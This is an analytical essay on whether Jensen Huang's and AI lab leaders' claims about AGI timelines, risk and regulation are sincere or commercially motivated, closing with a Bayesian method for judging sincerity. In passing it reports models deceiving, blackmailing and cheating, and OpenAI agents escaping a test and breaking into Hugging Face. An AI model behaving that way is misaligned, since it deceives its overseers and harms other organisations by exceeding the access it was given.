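# Belief and Commercial Interest in What Nvidia and the AI Labs Say About AGI Timelines

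## What Nvidia and the AI labs say about AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. During 2026, AI industry leaders disagreed publicly about how near it is, how dangerous it is and what governments should do about it. Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, describes AI as a powerful technology that good engineering can keep safe, and he dismisses talk of catastrophe. The heads of the companies building the most capable AI models, especially Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, say that AI better than people at most work is close and could go badly wrong. Each man's stated opinion suits his company, so many people ask whether he believes it.

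### The companies and the terms

Nvidia designs the chips that most advanced AI runs on. People in the industry call these chips and the data centers that house them compute. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) gives Nvidia's revenue for the quarter it reported in late August as $96 billion, up 106 percent on a year earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable models. They buy or rent vast amounts of compute and sell the use of the models they train on it. So the people Huang calls irresponsible are among Nvidia's best customers, either directly or through cloud companies.

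Nvidia and the AI labs both lobby Washington on AI law and on export controls, the US rules on which chips and AI models companies may sell abroad, above all to China. Huang thinks the United States will do best against China if it competes openly around the world, according to an Associated Press interview, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (Boak, 2026). Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

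Much of the disagreement about AGI is over what the term means. It has no universally accepted definition, as Fortune (2026) noted in March, after Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Fridman had proposed an unusual test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Researchers tend to use broader definitions. One widely cited definition requires an AI to match or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, turned that into a list of ten feats. According to Roytburg, they include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

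Amodei avoids the term AGI and speaks of "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay, *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, defines this as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it can finish a job lasting days or weeks on its own, asking questions where it needs to. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei's shorthand is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a much higher standard than matching a well-educated adult, and it comes close to what others call superintelligence, AI far beyond the best people at practically everything.

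### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who don't sell chips or models, make the best-developed case for calm about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They reject the habit, common to utopians and pessimists, of treating AI as something like a separate species.

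The argument rests on how technologies spread. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the paper, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention yields new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. In diffusion, a few early adopters start using the products, and then everybody else slowly rearranges their work and habits around them. A leap in invention does little to speed up diffusion, because organizations, laws and people change at their own speed. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, with people still in control. Its outline calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to shocks.

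Narayanan and Kapoor have had to explain more than once what they mean by "normal", because the word misleads people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they insist that it means neither mundane nor predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a large machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Even then, he argues, no milestone inside a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

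Huang does not seem to use the phrase "normal technology" himself, but two of his arguments are close in spirit to Narayanan and Kapoor's. His favorite comparison is the car. He told Boak that people once portrayed cars as killers of children, and that society then built sidewalks and crosswalks and taught children to stay out of the road. In a September interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, he insisted that AI is software with an objective and no will of its own, and that engineers can make it safe by isolating it and restricting what it can reach. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, by Dong Jing (董静) on a Chinese financial news site, has the fullest account of that part of the conversation.

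Huang's views on speed and scale are very different from what an essay about slow diffusion would suggest. Dong reports that Huang told Klein the world may need a billion times more computation than before, with hundreds of billions of AI agents calling on models without a person at the keyboard. On September 6, 2026, three days after OpenAI introduced its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". The post, which Kanchwala reprints in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, also mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia systems behind the model and the 400,000 chips "coming online next".

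A believer in normal technology could accept the declaration. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in one of their follow-up essays that AGI is not a milestone, and if reaching it changes nothing by itself, life could go on much as before. Huang has expressed a similar view. By the start of September, TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* had reported his opinion that AGI doesn't really matter, which is a little hard to reconcile with his congratulating a customer on having built it.

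### Three separate claims

When AGI will come, how dangerous it is and what government should do about it are separate questions, and a person can be candid about one while tailoring their answer to another to suit the audience. The speakers therefore can't all be placed on a single scale from "AGI is far off and harmless" to "AGI is near and deadly". Huang, for example, says AGI is here and harmless. He could sincerely think extinction is a silly fear and still announce AGI because the announcement sells chips. Amodei could believe his own forecast and still describe the danger as being as great or as small as he thinks will move Congress.

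Huang and OpenAI nearly agree on the date of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the Astra release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither he nor Huang named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Still, the claim has some support. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. The economist Basil Halperin, who measures AGI against a well-educated adult, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His own trial, which involved moving some old playlists to Spotify under three hours of supervision, used GPT-5.6, a model earlier than Astra.

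Before Brockman's statement, Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. In interviews that year, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a longer timeline of five to ten years for AGI, by which he meant a system with all the cognitive abilities people have.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI, his own and more demanding target, could be one to two years away, though possibly much further, and that there was "a very strong chance" of it within the next few years. He reasoned that models have improved predictably for a decade as developers added compute and training tasks. He added that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, so each generation was speeding up work on the next, and he thought AI might be one or two years from building its successor without help. Narayanan makes an exception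 to his own thesis for this feedback loop. The two men disagree less about how technologies normally spread than about whether AI has begun to improve itself, which evidence could settle.

None of this contradicts Huang. AGI by a loose standard may be here while the "country of geniuses" is still to come, so a headline that sets "AGI has arrived" against "one to two years away" compares two different things.

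Huang and Amodei do disagree about how dangerous AI is, though more narrowly than the insults suggest. Huang told CBS that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, but Amodei has not said that it will. Amodei rejects the idea that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and criticizes people who think about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He argues that training AI is closer to growing something than to building it, and that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He therefore considers losing control "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", though he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts. Huang's estimate covers only one extreme event within four years, so it does not rebut Amodei's claim about losing control.

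Klein also asked Huang about the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing societal collapse. Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton would partly agree, since he told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess" because nobody has the evidence to calculate one. But the same lack of evidence also counts against Huang's exact zero.

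Huang's tone hardened over the late summer. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, compares the September figure with his advice a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible because the advice was conditional, and he has kept the condition. According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, he told Klein that labs should not ship models they cannot control. Dong reports that he also complained that the labs put roughly 80 percent of their effort into capability and 20 percent into safety evaluation, while Nvidia spends 80 percent of its research and development on verification. He wants the labs to reverse that ratio, so he does consider safety a real problem, though an ordinary engineering one that his customers have neglected.

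**What government should do.** All of these people have changed position on policy. Huang told Boak in June that AI needed some regulation and safety standards. In September he was arguing that governments should apply existing laws before writing new ones, and should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than hypothetical harm. By then President Trump was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reported that Huang told him he "saw through" it. Yet Huang also backs outside auditors, and he told Klein that if labs insist nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, reported that remark as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity. Taken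 literally, it is a harsher remedy than anything Amodei was proposing in January, but it applies only if the labs insist their products can't be controlled.

In January, Amodei wanted voluntary action by companies and a few simple, limited rules, and he wanted to hold off on stronger measures until there was stronger evidence. He acknowledged that the skeptics might be right. By September, he was asking the whole industry to slow down and proposing independent safety evaluators and international cooperation. According to Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, Altman had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies but was now using much the same language as Amodei.

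People who take a calm view of AI can still support regulating it. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### The quarrel over motives

Huang questioned the labs' motives as well as their claims. In the CBS interview, which Hong quotes at length, he said that claims about the end of the world made no sense to him coming from the people making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". This inference is weak because he concludes that nobody holds a belief from the fact that he doesn't understand it. He also adds almost at once, "I don't know what their motives are."

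He does suspect, however, that some of the alarm drums up business for cybersecurity firms, and Scribner lists this among his recurring themes. Nvidia released its own safety software for AI agents the following week. On CBS he pressed a legal suspicion: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He told Klein that he meant antitrust and product liability laws, and that he had never before heard a chief executive ask for exemptions in order to control his own pace. This resembles the regulatory-capture charge that big companies welcome rules because rules burden small rivals more.

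As for the antitrust half of the complaint, a lab's request for protection from antitrust law does not by itself show whether the lab sincerely wants a slowdown or wants a cartel. The law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so a lab that sincerely wanted the whole industry to slow down would need some protection before it could sign an agreement. A lab that wanted a cartel would ask for the same protection, probably in the same words.

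Roytburg reports that after the September 6 post, Marcus asked whether Huang didn't have a financial incentive to declare AGI. TechSpot was blunter in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, which refers to the type of chip Nvidia is known for. Huang's calm about the danger of AI has drawn similar suspicion. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, Hong (2026) observes that keeping AI at full speed helps Nvidia sell more chips, but adds that a turn toward defending against rogue agents would sell chips too.

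Wanting something to be true can bias a belief, as money can. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes the popularity of their essay mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its author admits to wanting it too. Neither opinion is confined to people who profit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a newsletter and a forthcoming book, but they don't sell chips. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no model to promote. Huang and Amodei may each hold a profitable view for reasons unrelated to the profit.

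## What each company gains and loses by its claim

### Nvidia

Huang's calm about AI could benefit Nvidia most in China. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export rules. The next month, Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025) that Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion of inventory and given up $15 billion of sales. He put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what Nvidia was earning by mid-2026. Officials defend the controls by pointing to what an adversary could do with AI trained on such chips. That defense is much weaker if AI is ordinary software that engineers can make safe.

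Huang has had some success with this case. By July 2026 the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume exports of some AI chips to China, which Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) mentions alongside his warm relations with the president. But in March 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said he wasn't surprised that the Chinese government was now holding Nvidia back too, since China wants its own suppliers to grow. Even if Huang wins the argument in Washington, Nvidia might therefore recover much less than $50 billion.

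Nvidia would also rather sell to thousands of companies than depend on a few labs. In the April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Huang that five cloud companies supply 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Huang answered that most of the capacity they buy goes to their own customers, and that there are tens of thousands of AI companies. Patel replied that the customers who matter are labs like Anthropic and OpenAI, whose engineers are good enough to move to other chips and have a reason to because Nvidia's margins are about 70 percent. Huang said the premise was wrong. Yet he also said that the growth of Google's and Amazon's rival chips was "100% Anthropic", which would mean that one lab is responsible for the growth of two of Nvidia's competitors.

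Open models, which anyone can download, adjust and run, are one way for Nvidia to spread its business across more customers. According to Leng Mou's (冷眸) *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026), Huang told Klein that companies need open models to control their own infrastructure, and that 80 percent of American startups use Chinese ones. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) mentions in passing that Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, a popular platform for hosting such models. A law that made powerful open models hard to release would push those startups toward the labs that can bargain hardest with Nvidia. Nvidia has also invested in the labs. Patel cites reports of up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang says he invests in all of them because picking winners isn't his job.

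*Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang told a meeting hosted by King Charles in September that lawmakers should regulate products. Product law applies mainly to the company that ships the product, and Nvidia mostly sells the chips that AI products run on. Huang is therefore recommending a system in which his customers carry most of the legal risk. He has another reason to like strict liability for labs, because OpenAI's runaway agents broke into Hugging Face.

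Excitement about AGI helps Nvidia sell chips, and the company needs buyers for years ahead. Patel said its filings showed almost $100 billion in purchase commitments to suppliers, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis expected $250 billion. Huang said he gets those suppliers to expand by telling their chief executives how big the industry will be, and that they invest because they trust him to sell what they make. His pitch to customers, as he told Klein in the interview that Dong summarizes, is that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to build and can rent for $40 billion to $50 billion a year. He told Stratechery in March that land, power and the building account for only $15 billion to $17 billion of such a project. The rest goes to computing, networking and storage, much of which Nvidia sells.

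Excitement about AGI also causes Nvidia trouble over exports, because officials have a better reason to keep its chips out of China if those chips have produced AGI. Nvidia therefore benefits if people think AI is immensely capable but not especially dangerous. This is more or less what Huang says, though he would also say it if he sincerely believed it.

### The labs

Huang has explained well why labs need investors to expect great things. He told Patel that he once assumed Anthropic could raise money from venture capitalists like any other startup, but later saw that no venture fund would put $5 billion to $10 billion into an AI lab. Google and Amazon did, and Anthropic used their chips in return. The sums have grown since. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical opinion piece, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a potential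 market of $30 trillion, and had just made a profit two quarters in a row.

Huang has given a bigger number. He told Stratechery in 2025 that AI would take computer companies from an industry worth about $1 trillion to one worth about $50 trillion, because they would sell labor as well as tools. Neither his figure nor the smaller one makes sense unless AI does a large share of the world's paid work. Nvidia and Anthropic are therefore much closer in what they promise commercially than one would expect from their chief executives' quarrel.

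The need to raise money is a decent explanation for a lab's prediction of "powerful AI in one to two years", but a poor one for its warning that "we might lose control of it". Huang told Stratechery in March that frightening talk helps "doomers" with their fundraising, presumably because investors infer that a product that needs guarding is powerful. But such warnings also give investors reason to worry that a regulator may one day block the product, or that a court may make the company pay for harm the product causes.

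Warnings may do more for recruitment. Dina reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter about the competitive pressure that keeps any one company from slowing down, and that Klein raised it with Huang. A lab chief who dismissed that worry would risk alienating his own researchers, who could easily find work elsewhere.

Export controls also benefit the labs, because their Chinese rivals have to train models with fewer and worse chips. The White House science adviser has accused one of these rivals, Moonshot AI, of copying Anthropic's technology by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls. Anthropic gains from them, so its support is weak evidence that it fears Chinese AI. A lab that only wanted weaker competitors would also support the controls.

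Speaking up can also expose a company to lawsuits and political attacks, however. When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued all four companies, arguing that an agreed slowdown lowers the value of what they pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" when Amodei was already fighting the White House and the Pentagon over how the government should use AI.

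Public fear hurts the labs' business directly because they need data centers, which towns can refuse to have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider anxiety about jobs, and said that Anthropic had pledged to cover the rise in electricity prices its data centers cause. His own predictions of job losses have added to that anxiety. Huang also says alarm is reducing local support for the industry, and he worries that AI is losing popularity in American polls.

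| Company | What its leaders say | What that gains | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AGI has arrived; engineering can keep AI safe; existing laws are enough | Chip orders; a case for selling to China; freer rules for open models | AGI talk strengthens the case for export controls; friction with labs it supplies and partly owns |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI may be one to two years off and could escape control; government should test and block dangerous models | Investors before a share sale; safety-minded staff; weaker Chinese rivals; rules that it can afford | White House hostility; an antitrust suit; public fear of its own product |
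| OpenAI | The AGI era has begun; the country needs consistent federal safety rules | Investors; staff; one set of rules in place of many | The same suit; closer scrutiny of its own accidents |
| Google | AGI in five to ten years; labs should coordinate on pace | Demand for its chips as well as its models; rules that it can afford | The same suit; slower growth in demand for computing |
| Meta | Superintelligence is in sight; AI needs few new rules | Freedom to release and use models as it likes | Less trust from people who want safeguards |

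### One layer against another

Patel's interview questions Huang about exports more thoroughly than any other. Patel said that he didn't know whether selling chips to China was a good idea and that he was playing devil's advocate. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced a few days earlier. It had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system designed to be secure. Anthropic had held the model back so that American companies could repair their software first. Patel argued that they had time to do so because American labs had more compute and reached this capability before Chinese labs. He added that more compute lets more copies of a model run at once, and that a million automated hackers would do more harm than a thousand.

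Huang's main answer was that China already has enough computing power. He said that Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary capacity, which China has in abundance. He added that China makes 60 percent or more of the world's mainstream chips, has half of the world's AI researchers, and has enough spare electricity to make up for older chips by wiring more of them together. Patel cited estimates that China produces about a tenth of America's computing power, and comparisons that put Huawei's 910C chip at a half to a third of Nvidia's H200. Huang replied that China would then use twice as many chips.

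Patel denied that there is a threshold beyond which more chips would make no difference to China. Any additional compute helps, he said, because it can train a better model or run more copies of one. If Patel is right, Huang's point about electricity weakens his own case, since a country with empty, powered data centers can use every imported chip immediately. Huang did not dispute that more compute helps, but he asked Patel to acknowledge in return that any additional sale benefits the American technology industry.

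His other answer was about who wins the market. Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake: energy at the bottom, then chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He asked why Patel would have one layer "lose an entire market so that you could benefit another layer", and why he was so fixated on models and on "that one company". Patel said because the models make offensive capabilities possible and need compute to run. Huang replied that energy, chips and researchers make them possible, a list that includes what Nvidia sells. A little later he said of Chinese customers, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

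Huang meant by "so what" that America gets something in exchange. Programmers who learn on Nvidia's software tend to stay with it. If Chinese developers move to Huawei, their open models will run best on Huawei's chips, and countries that adopt the models will buy the chips. Patel doubted that customers would be locked in this way, because Tesla and Apple had sold heavily in China without locking anyone in, and American labs already run their models on several kinds of chip. Huang insisted that computing platforms are much harder to leave than cars, and the history of Intel's processors partly supports him.

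Patel also thought Huang contradicted himself by saying both that China could manage without Nvidia and that it wanted Nvidia's better chips. Huang replied, coherently, that people who can't get the better product take the worse one. But exports are harmless only if the worse product can replace the better one almost completely, and Huang offered little evidence for that beyond Huawei's record year and a vague reference to "millions" of chips. When Patel asked him directly to grant that selling compute had a potential downside, Huang talked about the downside of not selling it.

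Huang had made the same complaint to Stratechery in May 2025, when he called it nonsensical to "protect one layer at the expense of everything else", so this doesn't look like an argument put together for one interview. He talks about models as one product among many and about winning as market share. That is consistent both with never having taken the "country of geniuses" seriously and with having a great many chips to sell. He is right that export controls move money and power from chip companies to model companies, but Patel asked whether they also make an attack less likely, which doesn't depend on who profits.

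### The regulatory-capture argument

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The accusation has four parts:

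1. Anthropic makes AI sound more dangerous than it has reason to believe.
2. Its warnings persuade legislators to pass new rules.
3. Those rules burden smaller companies more than they burden Anthropic.
4. Anthropic issues the warnings in order to get this advantage.

*Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) recounts that Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His polite reply doesn't show that the fear was justified. Later, Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face bore out part of what Anthropic had predicted about hacking, but they don't show that AI threatens humanity.

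Nobody disputes that Anthropic has influenced legislators. Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes these as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

Sacks's version is weakest in its claim about smaller companies. Amodei published a reply a week later, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. New York's law uses the same threshold, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by The Paypers, and most of the startups that a venture capitalist worries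 about fall below it.

Yann LeCun's version of the accusation is harder to answer. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of trying to capture AI regulation. He warned that if the fear campaign succeeded, a few companies would control the technology. In his account, the harm falls on open models, and a revenue exemption does little to protect them because the strongest ones come from large companies.

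Anthropic's newer proposals strengthen LeCun's version. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold, and for a government power to block or reverse a release that proved too dangerous. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can quickly reverse a release, but a company can't recall a model that the public has already downloaded. A compute threshold spares small firms, but any company that wants to compete with Anthropic has to cross it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would bring new accusations of locking in dominance. Such accusations followed, including one in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece about fears that "conveniently crush his competition".

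In November, Amodei went further and proposed five principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as including a "speed limit". A speed limit on every company tends to preserve their current order, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently ahead.

The best evidence about Anthropic's motive is how it responded to SB 1047, a strict bill that California's legislature debated in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. A company that wanted burdensome rules would have had no reason to weaken the bill. Amodei's explanation is that nobody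 yet knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

A suspicious reader can answer that Anthropic wanted light rules while it was behind and heavier ones once it was ahead. The dates fit that explanation, but they fit Amodei's equally well, because the models became more dangerous over the same two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of hype and regulatory capture, but this acknowledgment doesn't prove either explanation.

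Anthropic's critics also disagree about what regulation would do to it. Sacks thinks it would help Anthropic at the expense of startups. Trump says that strong regulation would drive the leading AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and wonders why they would ask for it. If Trump is right about the effect, Sacks's theory of regulatory capture is wrong. By August 2026 Sacks was making a different criticism, that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

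Huang has made the general accusation several times. In July he told Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage", and on CBS he spoke of ulterior reasons. His more specific charge, that labs want relief from antitrust and product liability law, is partly true of Amodei, who asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. The waiver would give labs some relief from antitrust law but would not reduce their liability for unsafe products. Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting. Amodei's caution about antitrust looks reasonable, since the subscribers' lawsuit came within a week. He may not get his waiver, though. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

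### Meta, Google and Altman

Companies in the same business make different claims, which suggests that commercial interest alone doesn't decide what they say. Meta trains large models, but its position on danger and regulation has been much closer to Huang's than to Amodei's. It opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it set up political committees to back state candidates who favor light regulation. It agrees with the labs on timing. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight".

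Meta's finances can account for this. It makes its money from advertising, so it doesn't need to persuade investors to pay for each new model, and it had released its best-known models openly, which strict rules would have made harder. But this explanation narrows the claim from "labs talk up danger" to "companies that sell access to closed models talk up danger", and does so after Meta's position was already known. LeCun fits even the narrower claim badly. While at Meta, he kept saying that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, even as the company spent tens of billions of dollars on them. He has since left to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he now has a financial interest in his skepticism, but he held that view before he had the interest.

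Google makes both chips and models, and its interests are so varied that they would fit almost anything Hassabis said about AGI. Patel noted that two of the three best models, Google's own Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, were products of Google's chips, and that Anthropic had just agreed to take several gigawatts more of them. As a chip supplier, Google should want what Huang wants, which is more computing everywhere and no slowdown. As a lab, it should want what Amodei wants. Hassabis has given one of the longer timelines among lab leaders and has supported a coordinated slowdown. His position could be explained by Google having no Chinese chip business like Nvidia's to protect, and enough advertising income not to need an exciting forecast. If he had said that AGI was two years away, that could have been explained as a way to sell chips.

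Altman has changed direction on AI regulation twice. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was welcoming a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

OpenAI was selling access to closed models throughout, so its type of business can't explain the changes in its position, but its circumstances might. In 2023 it led the field, and licenses protect companies that are ahead. By 2025 a new administration that disliked regulation had taken office. By 2026, in Karpf's words, Anthropic was "beating OpenAI at its own game", and a company that has fallen behind may welcome a slower race. But OpenAI's own agents had also just escaped from a test and hacked another company, which might have changed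 its mind about safety rules. Another difficulty for the commercial explanation of 2026 is that Altman was asking for something the president had loudly rejected, whereas his opposition to prior approval in 2025 had matched what the government wanted.

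## How a sincere forecast can be told from an interested one

Commercial interest can explain nearly anything an executive says about AGI. It could explain either a long or a short forecast from Hassabis, so finding a commercial motive doesn't show whether a speaker means what he says. A better method is to compare several explanations of the same statement by asking what else the speaker would say and do if each were true.

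### Five explanations of a convenient claim

The most charitable explanation is that the speaker reached the forecast independently and it happens to suit him. Huang has spent more than thirty years building complicated machines that work, and an engineer with that experience might easily conclude that AI can be made to work safely too. Amodei says he extrapolates from a decade of steady improvement. Such coincidences are common because there are a limited number of positions on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and nearly all of them suit some company.

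Critics more often suspect a strategic statement, a claim made for its effect, and one that the speaker doesn't believe. On this account, Huang privately thinks AI might escape its makers' control but denies it so that Washington will let him sell chips to China, and a lab chief privately expects powerful AI in fifteen years but says two because investors are about to value his company. But a calculated statement can still be sincere, because an executive may say what he believes knowing that it will sell.

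Motivated belief is sincere but biased by the speaker's wishes. Huang spends his days with customers whose products work, and he hears about the dangers partly from people who want to restrict his exports. A lab chief works among colleagues who own shares in the company and have watched one model after another succeed. If this biased their forecasts, neither would be lying or aware of the bias.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another possibility in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. That indifference fits Huang's announcements of AGI better than it fits his denials of danger. He has declared AGI's arrival twice, the second time without naming a test, while also holding that it doesn't really matter. A lab chief who announced AGI without defining it would invite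 the same suspicion. Amodei's long definition of powerful AI is some evidence that he cares whether he is right, because people can check a detailed prediction and find it wrong.

The belief may have come before the commercial interest. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. People who expected AGI founded or joined labs, and people who thought it was nonsense worked elsewhere. This selection explains less about Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips. A weaker form may still apply, since a chief executive who was frightened of AI would have been less likely to bet his company on it.

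Lab founders can sincerely agree that AGI is near, but their agreement is weaker evidence because people who already believe this are more likely to found labs. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, similarly name self-selection as one reason why stock analysts may be sincerely too optimistic about the companies they cover.

The explanations can also combine. Amodei may have helped found Anthropic because he expected powerful AI, and years of raising money for the company may since have shortened his timeline.

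### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a lab chief is a believer, who expects powerful AI soon, or a salesman, who doesn't expect it but says he does. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds that the forecaster is a believer rather than a salesman, before seeing a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a believer would produce that evidence, divided by the probability that a salesman would. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which the reader should hold after seeing the evidence.

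The numbers in this example are invented. The reader starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the lab chief believes his forecast rather than making it to sell his product. He tells an interviewer that powerful AI is two years away. He would say this with probability 0.9 if he believed it, and with the same probability if he were only selling. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1, and a hundred more such interviews would not change them.

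Then the lab chief does something expensive, such as holding back a finished product for months. A believer would do this with probability 0.4 and a salesman with probability 0.05. The ratio is 8, so even odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89 percent. A more suspicious reader who began at 1 to 4 would end at 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. Both readers now think the lab chief is probably a believer, though they still disagree about how probable it is.

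In this example, 60 percent of believers don't hold the product back. If the lab chief doesn't hold it back either, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63, and a reader who began at even odds should still give him a 39 percent chance of being a believer. The lack of a sacrifice is therefore much weaker evidence of insincerity than a sacrifice is of sincerity.

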